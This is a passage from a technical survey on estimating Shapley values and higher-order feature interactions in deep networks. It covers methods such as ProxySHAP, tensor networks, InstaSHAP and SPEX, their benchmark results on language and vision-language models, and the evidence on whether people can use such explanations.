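Muschalik and colleagues used their shapiq package, which includes 100 benchmark games and exact scores for 2,042 configurations of them, to compare the methods. For games with up to 16 players, which have at most 65,536 coalitions, they stored the value of every coalition. Regression methods were the most accurate for explaining individual predictions. Methods that sample coalitions of each size separately were best for valuing training data, probably because the amount of data strongly affects a model's performance. SHAP-IQ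 and methods that sample orderings were moderately accurate.

Regression became less accurate when interactions among large groups dominated the game, so it may not measure such interactions well in a deep network.

Modelling interactions can also help estimate ordinary Shapley values. *PolySHAP* (2026) adds interaction terms to Kernel SHAP's regression and converts the result into more accurate Shapley values. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) saves computation by ignoring any part of $v$ that is the same for a coalition and its complement, because that part has no effect on Shapley values. The pair correction above is one such part, since a coalition and its complement split the same pairs.

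### Tree-based models as stand-ins

Decision trees allow exact calculations without listing every coalition. In a tree whose inputs record which features are present, each leaf adds its value to $v(S)$ if $S$ contains certain features and lacks certain others. Each leaf therefore defines a simple game whose dividends have a known formula, so one pass over the leaves gives an interaction score. A group of features scores zero if its features never occur together on a path from the root to a leaf.

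A deep network has no leaves, but one can fit trees to its outputs. ProxySHAP, by Thies and colleagues, evaluates the network on a sample of coalitions, trains an ensemble of trees to predict $v$, and computes the trees' interaction scores exactly. Writing $\hat v$ for the trees' prediction, linearity gives

$$I_S(v)=I_S(\hat v)+I_S(v-\hat v).$$

The last term corrects for the trees' errors, and ProxySHAP estimates it with a sampling method like SHAP-IQ's. The correction reliably improves single-feature scores but can make interaction scores worse. For groups of $k\ge2$ features, the correction's variance has an upper bound proportional to $d^{k-1}/K$, where $K$ is the number of sampled coalitions. For groups of three drawn from 100 features, $K$ would have to be much larger than 10,000 to make this bound small. Thies and colleagues recommend the correction mainly when there are fewer than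 30 features.

Across 54 datasets, including images, text and graphs, ProxySHAP had lower errors than KernelSHAP-IQ and the earlier tree-based method ProxySPEX, often by several orders of magnitude. ProxySHAP also works with thousands of features, and one explanation of the image-and-text model SigLIP-2 took only 2,048 model calls.

### Tensor networks

*Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* uses a different stand-in, a function in which no variable is multiplied by itself. Such a function can also be evaluated when features are only partly present. In the running example, giving each feature a degree of presence $t_i$ between 0 and 1 produces $2t_1+4t_1t_2+6t_1t_2t_3$. When all the other degrees equal $t$, the slope in $t_1$ is $2+4t+6t^2$. The average of this slope from $t=0$ to $t=1$ is 6, the Shapley value of feature 1. *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) gives the corresponding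 rule for pairs, which averages the second derivative. For {1, 2}, this derivative is $4+6t$, and its average is 7.

With $d$ features, the slope is a polynomial of degree at most $d-1$, so its values at $d$ points determine it. But the function can have $2^d$ coefficients. A tensor network stores them compactly as a chain or tree of small linked tables, which also makes the function fast to evaluate.

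The scores are exact for the fitted function but not for the original network. If the fitted function's coalition values are wrong by at most $\epsilon$, the Shapley values can be wrong by up to $2\epsilon$, the pair indices by up to $4\epsilon$ and the indices of groups of $k$ by up to $2^k\epsilon$.

*Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* reports tests on small neural networks with eight to ten input features. Each tensor network took about 250 calls to the original network to fit and could then explain 100 neighbouring inputs. The table gives the cosine similarity between the estimated and exact scores for a diabetes dataset, where 1 is a perfect match. The tensor network's times include a share of the fitting time.

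| Group size | Tensor network: similarity | Time | KernelSHAP-IQ, 1,000 calls: similarity | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.994 | 68 ms | 0.980 | 635 ms |
| 2 | 0.637 | 69 ms | 0.633 | 633 ms |
| 3 | 0.143 | 71 ms | 0.175 | 738 ms |

The paper's headline speedup of 25 to 1,000 times excludes fitting time; including it reduces the speedup in this table to about nine to ten times. Neither method recovered the three-feature interactions. The comparison may also be unfair to KernelSHAP-IQ, because ten features have only 1,024 coalitions, and a regression on 1,000 calls should be almost exact if most of the calls evaluate distinct coalitions.

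### InstaSHAP: training an additive model

FastSHAP, which Jethani and colleagues published in 2022, trains a network to predict the Shapley values of any input, so that each new explanation takes a single forward pass. InstaSHAP, by Enouen and Liu, trains a generalized additive model instead. For interactions of up to $k$ features, it minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,S}\left[\left(v(x,S)-\sum_{T\subseteq S,\;|T|\le k}\phi_T(x_T)\right)^2\right],$$

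where $x$ comes from the data and $S$ is a random coalition, drawn according to the weights in the best-fit definition of Shapley values. Hiding a feature during training removes every term that contains it. The terms therefore learn to approximate the model's decomposition under conditional removal. Dividing each term equally among its features then gives approximate Shapley values.

On artificial data with ten features, InstaSHAP approximated Shapley values more accurately than FastSHAP. However, its additive model leaves out interactions of more than $k$ features. On the bird photographs, even the best additive model was far less accurate than the ordinary network, so InstaSHAP's explanations would be fast but could miss much of what the network does.

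### Which methods run on a deep network as it stands?

| Method | Runs on an unmodified network? | Requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluating every coalition | Yes | Few features |
| Grouping or sampling orderings for ASVs | Yes | A causal graph and estimates of conditional averages |
| SHAP-IQ and KernelSHAP-IQ | Yes | Enough model calls for the chosen order |
| ProxySHAP | Yes | Trees that fit the network's coalition values well |
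| Exact tree formulas | No | A tree-based model |
| Tensor networks | Only through a stand-in | A good fit near the input |
| InstaSHAP | Only through a stand-in | Training an additive model that matches the network |

### Errors in the value function

Even an analyst who evaluates every coalition may get the scores wrong, because marginal removal estimates each $v(S)$ from a limited number of background examples. To test how this affects interactions, Bordt and von Luxburg used a function that resembles a checkerboard in $k$ dimensions. It outputs 0 or 1 depending on the cell, and knowing fewer than $k$ coordinates gives no information about the output. The only true effect is therefore the interaction of all $k$ features.

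One experiment computed all the scores for ten features, using between 100 and 1,000,000 samples for each evaluation of $v$. With few samples, false effects appeared for smaller groups of features. For $k=3$, these disappeared as the sample grew, and the estimate of the three-way interaction was precise. For $k=7$, the computation reliably detected the seven-way interaction but could not measure it precisely with any reasonable number of samples.

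The size of the false effects can be calculated from the definitions. If each axis has an even number of equal cells, $v(S)$ should be ½ whenever at least one of the $k$ features is missing, and the true interaction is ½ or −½. An average over $M$ samples is typically off by about $0.5/\sqrt M$, and the dividends add and subtract many of these errors. With a million samples, the absolute values of the false dividends of all smaller groups sum to about 0.004 for $k=3$ and about 0.19 for $k=7$.

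In a nearest-neighbour classifier of commuting times, Bordt and von Luxburg's bar charts also showed false interactions among four and five features when each evaluation used 500 background examples. With 5,000, the charts looked almost the same as with all 133,549 training examples. Single-feature scores were precise even with 500 examples, but many small higher-order scores were still imprecise with 5,000. The charts were more stable than the individual scores because each bar segment adds up many of them. An analyst should therefore repeat the calculation with a different background sample before reporting the score of a single large group of features.

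## Higher-order interactions measured in deep networks

In *SHAP-IQ*, Fumagalli and colleagues explain how DistilBERT scores the sentiment of a film review. At order 3, n-Shapley values give high positive scores to the groups "is not", "not bad" and "'ll love this". The word "not" often counts against a film, but next to "bad" it counts in the film's favour. A single score for "not" combines these effects.

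Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) show in *SPEX* how this can mislead a reader. In the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", single-word methods give positive scores to both "never" and "fails". Suppose a network's score is 0 with both words masked, −1 with only one of them present and 1 with both present. The dividends are then −1 for each word and 3 for the pair, so each word's Shapley value is $-1+\tfrac32=0.5$, which is positive even though either word alone lowers the score.

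### Searching long texts for large interactions

Methods that list every group up to a chosen size become impractical for long texts. SPEX avoids the list by searching only for large interactions. It uses the Fourier coefficients of the value function,

$$F(T)=\frac1{2^d}\sum_{S\subseteq N}(-1)^{|S\cap T|}\,v(S),$$

which are the Banzhaf interaction indices divided by $(-2)^{|T|}$. Like dividends, they determine every value of $v$, but they are less sensitive to noise because each one averages over all coalitions. The dividend of ten features adds and subtracts 1,024 outputs, so independent errors of size $\sigma$ in the outputs produce an error of about $32\sigma$. Kang and colleagues report that an earlier algorithm, which searched for dividends directly, failed in practice for this reason.

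SPEX assumes that only a few Fourier coefficients are large, and finds them in three steps:

1. Choose masks that sort the coefficients at random into 256 bins, so that the network's outputs reveal the sum of each bin. Many bins then contain at most one large coefficient.
2. Repeat the measurements with chosen sets of features switched from present to absent or the reverse. A coefficient changes sign if its group contains an odd number of the switched features. The pattern of signs works like a message in an error-correcting code and identifies the group despite some noise.
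3. Subtract the coefficients found so far and search the bins again. SPEX uses three different random sortings, so coefficients that share a bin in one sorting can separate in another.

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews with DistilBERT and on two question-answering tasks, HotpotQA and DROP, with Llama 3.2 3B, a small open-weight language model. HotpotQA requires combining sentences from several Wikipedia articles, and DROP requires operations such as counting or addition on the contents of a paragraph. For both question-answering tasks, the value function measures how likely the model is to produce its original answer.

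They then drew 10,000 new random masks for each text and compared the predicted outputs with the real ones. In the table, an $R^2$ of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always predicting the average output.

| Task and number of inputs | Terms found | SPEX | Banzhaf values | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 64–127 words | 118 | 0.87 | 0.66 | −1.17 |
| Reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 82 | 0.71 | 0.59 | −17.31 |
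| DROP, 32–63 words | 77 | 0.58 | 0.29 | −0.07 |
| DROP, 512–1,023 words | 36 | 0.55 | 0.48 | −0.23 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 73 | 0.63 | 0.53 | −0.31 |

Banzhaf values are the fair comparison because they are the best additive fit when all masks count equally, as in this test. Shapley values must sum to the full output, which can make them fit badly when about half the words are missing. In the running example, even the exact Shapley values have an $R^2$ of 0.03, compared with 0.70 for Banzhaf values with a fitted constant.

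Interactions therefore improve the predictions, by amounts ranging from slight to large, but much of the output in the question-answering tasks remains unexplained. SPEX reached an $R^2$ of 1.00 for reviews of 8 to 15 words, but this is less impressive because its budget for reviews of 12 to 14 words was 21,504 model calls, more than the number of possible coalitions.

HotpotQA also allows a check that does not depend on masking, because people have marked the sentences needed for each answer. SPEX's strongest interactions matched the marked sentences better than did those found by Faith-Shap and Faith-Banzhaf at order 3. In one case with 128 sentences, SPEX's strongest three-way interaction consisted of exactly the three marked sentences.

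SPEX needs tens of thousands of model calls for each long text. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduce this about tenfold by fitting boosted decision trees to the model's outputs on masked inputs and extracting the Fourier coefficients from the trees. They tested it on inputs of up to 512 words, and about 200 coefficients were enough to preserve the fit on reviews and image captions. ProxySPEX predicted outputs on new masked inputs roughly 15% to 25% better than a Lasso without interactions. However, Thies and colleagues point out that the scores describe the trees rather than the network.

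The method relies on a hierarchy that Butler and colleagues observed in two tasks. In over 80% of cases where a group had a large coefficient, the groups formed by leaving out one member had large coefficients too. This hierarchy helps the search, but it does not show that the smaller groups have joint effects of their own, because the Fourier transform itself creates such a pattern. For example, a single dividend of 6 for three features, with no other effects, produces eight Fourier coefficients, each of magnitude 0.75.

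The players can also be parts of the network, such as attention heads, which move information between tokens. Butler and colleagues switched off attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B and measured the model's accuracy on history questions. In the first three layers, the heads contributed mostly independently. Interactions were stronger in later layers, especially between heads in the same layer. On a test set of 111 questions, removing heads chosen with ProxySPEX left the model more accurate than removing heads chosen with the Lasso.

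### Images and captions

Models such as CLIP and SigLIP-2 score how well a caption matches an image. Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, treat image patches and text tokens as players and score the interaction between every pair. Because CLIP encodes the image and the text separately, they can combine each masked image with each masked text. A thousand masked versions of each give a million values of $v$ with only a thousand runs of each encoder.

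One test combined pictures of up to four objects into a single image and checked whether each word interacted with the right object. Random scores would get 0.25. Shapley values scored 0.70 with one object but only 0.37 with four, while pairwise Shapley interactions scored 0.83 and 0.86 respectively. Shapley values cannot do well on this test because they give a patch the same score for every word, but the result still shows that the pairwise interactions link words to the right parts of the image.

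Such links can show that a model matched an image and text correctly but for a bad reason. In one image, the strongest interaction was between the word "doll" and a patch showing the word "dollar". Baniecki and colleagues comment that the model could be called right for the wrong reasons.

The scores depend on how much of the input the masks leave visible. Keeping each token with a probability of 0.7 gave explanations that worked better when less than half of the input was missing, and a probability of 0.3 worked better when more was missing. *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) separates these cases by defining a pair's interaction for each number of other features present. In the running example, it would report the discrete derivatives of features 1 and 2, 4 and 10, separately instead of averaging them to 7. (The paper calls the number of other features the "order",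 a word that elsewhere means the size of the group.)

The choice of players also matters. Rymarski, Rempała and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining BiomedCLIP with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions Supported by Tree-Gram Parsing*, explain a model that matches medical images with captions. The model splits "saddle embolus", a type of blood clot, into "sad", "dle", "embol" and "us", so the usual method scores each fragment separately. Rymarski and colleagues instead use a grammar parser to group words into phrases, which reduces the number of players in long captions from more than 70 to fewer than 15.

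Grouping improved adjusted $R^2$, which penalises extra terms and so favours shorter explanations. In a test that added and removed the most important parts, phrases scored 0.79 and fragments 0.73 on short captions, but fragments did slightly better on long ones.

Butler and colleagues studied interactions between an image classifier's training examples instead of between pixels. They used results from 300,000 training runs, each on a random half of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled pictures. Some training images had overlapping effects on a prediction, often because they looked alike. Others, sometimes from different classes, helped more together than their separate effects would suggest. Butler and colleagues acknowledge that their rule for finding such combinations is only a heuristic.

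### Where n-Shapley values and ASVs have been tried

The evidence for n-Shapley values on deep networks is narrower than the evidence for interactions in general. Fumagalli and colleagues computed them for DistilBERT on short reviews, but their tests on ResNet18 measured the accuracy of estimated interaction scores, not whether the scores explain the classifier well. SPEX and the image-text studies use Fourier coefficients or Banzhaf interactions for their searches, so their results do not show that n-Shapley values would work equally well on long inputs.

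SPEX, ProxySPEX and the image-text methods do not use a causal order either. Frye and colleagues, and Heskes and colleagues, tested ASVs on networks using tables, brain signals and artificial data. For text, one could add words in reading order, as Frye and colleagues did with time steps. In the "never fails" example, "never" would then get −1 and "fails" would get 2, because the second word receives the whole joint effect. Because reading order is not a causal graph, these scores would be hard to interpret as causes.

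### Do networks use only a few interactions?

Quanshi Zhang and colleagues go further than the assumption behind SPEX and argue that trained networks generally encode only a few interactions. They measure these interactions by dividends and regard them as the network's concepts. The argument goes back to *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs* (2021). *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Symbolic Concepts* (2023) aims to prove that sparsity usually emerges in well-trained networks, meaning that a small number of interactions can represent the network's output with low error.

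Several experiments support this. *HarsanyiNet* (2023) reports a few large dividends and many near zero, and *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) finds the same pattern in several language models. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) reports that the largest 3% or 5% of interactions reproduce a language model's outputs on all masked inputs with very little error. This is stronger evidence than a plot of interaction sizes, because a thousand terms that are each 1% of the largest look negligible on a plot, but their absolute values add up to ten times the largest.

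Still, 3% of the terms may be a lot. For ten words it is about 31 terms, three times the number of words, and for 20 words it is about 31,000. The test also computes the dividends from every masked output and then uses them to reproduce those same outputs, so it shows that the outputs are compressible but doesn't show whether the dividends can predict new ones.

SPEX does predict new ones, but its results for long texts are harder to interpret. The number of terms it found fell from 370 for the shortest reviews to 82 for the longest, while $R^2$ fell from 1.00 to 0.71. Either many small interactions matter in long reviews, or the search missed some large ones. Kang and colleagues warn that SPEX can fail if the interactions are not sparse, so a short list from SPEX is not independent evidence of sparsity.

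Sparsity also depends on the kinds of terms used to write the function. The running example has only three nonzero dividends, but all eight of its Fourier coefficients are nonzero. A network that outputs 1 when at least one of ten cues is present follows a very simple rule, yet all 1,023 of its dividends are 1 or −1. Li and Zhang, in work that Butler and colleagues cite, define a separate "or" interaction that would express this rule in a single term. Adding such an interaction is reasonable for a compact description, but the number of terms then partly reflects which types of interaction are allowed.

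The baseline has a similar effect. The product $x_1x_2$ at the input (3, 3) has one nonzero dividend with a baseline of 0 and three with a baseline of 1, not counting the constant. Anyone who claims that a network uses few interactions therefore needs to specify the baseline, the form of the terms and the permitted error.

*Explaining Generalization Power of a DNN Using Interactive Concepts* (2023) calls these interactions concepts, but acknowledges that no theory guarantees they match human concepts. It supports the term with evidence that the same interactions tend to recur in different examples of a category and in different networks. This recurrence makes them less likely to be accidents of one network, but it could also arise because networks trained on similar data react to masks in similar ways.

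### Can people use the results?

The best debugging example is a modified trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people on the track. There is no reason to pull the lever, yet GPT-4o mini, a 2024 OpenAI model, answered correctly only 8% of the time. *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang et al., 2026) reports that Shapley values attributed the errors to the two occurrences of "trolley", but replacing them with words such as "tram" made little difference. SPEX detected a four-way interaction between both occurrences, "pulling" and "lever". Replacing all four words with synonyms reduced the failure rate to nearly zero.

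Here the explanation led to a change that fixed the error, which is better evidence for it than a good fit to masked text. The evidence would be stronger if a test had replaced only "pulling" and "lever", since changing those two words might have been enough to fix the error. The result is consistent with Kang and colleagues' suspicion that the model had overfitted to the familiar version of the puzzle.

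There is less evidence from user studies, and it is mixed. Baniecki and colleagues cite extensive studies by Liang and colleagues as showing that people need to see pairwise interactions to understand complex models that combine several kinds of input. *MultiViz* (2022) describes a way to test this, in which participants try to predict a model's output from explanations with or without interactions, such as those between words and image regions. But in *EUCA* (2021), only a few participants could correctly read a heatmap of two interacting features. Participants wanted to choose which pairs to see, and the study recommends that software suggest the important ones.

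Interactions among larger groups of features are likely to be harder to read. Muschalik and colleagues warn that displaying higher-order interactions may cause "information overload" and lead users to misinterpret the model. The SPEX and ProxySPEX papers also acknowledge that their results are hard to read and need better visualisation. One response is to divide the features into a few groups, as iSHAP does. In *Succinct Interaction-Aware Explanations*, Xu, Cüppers and Vreeken (2024) use a statistical test to avoid grouping features that only seem to interact, and balance the explanation's accuracy against its length.

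A better fit to the model does not show which of these formats helps people most. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues found that common measures of explanation quality did not match how well people made decisions with Shapley explanations. They warn that these measures may favour explanations that make people trust a model too readily.
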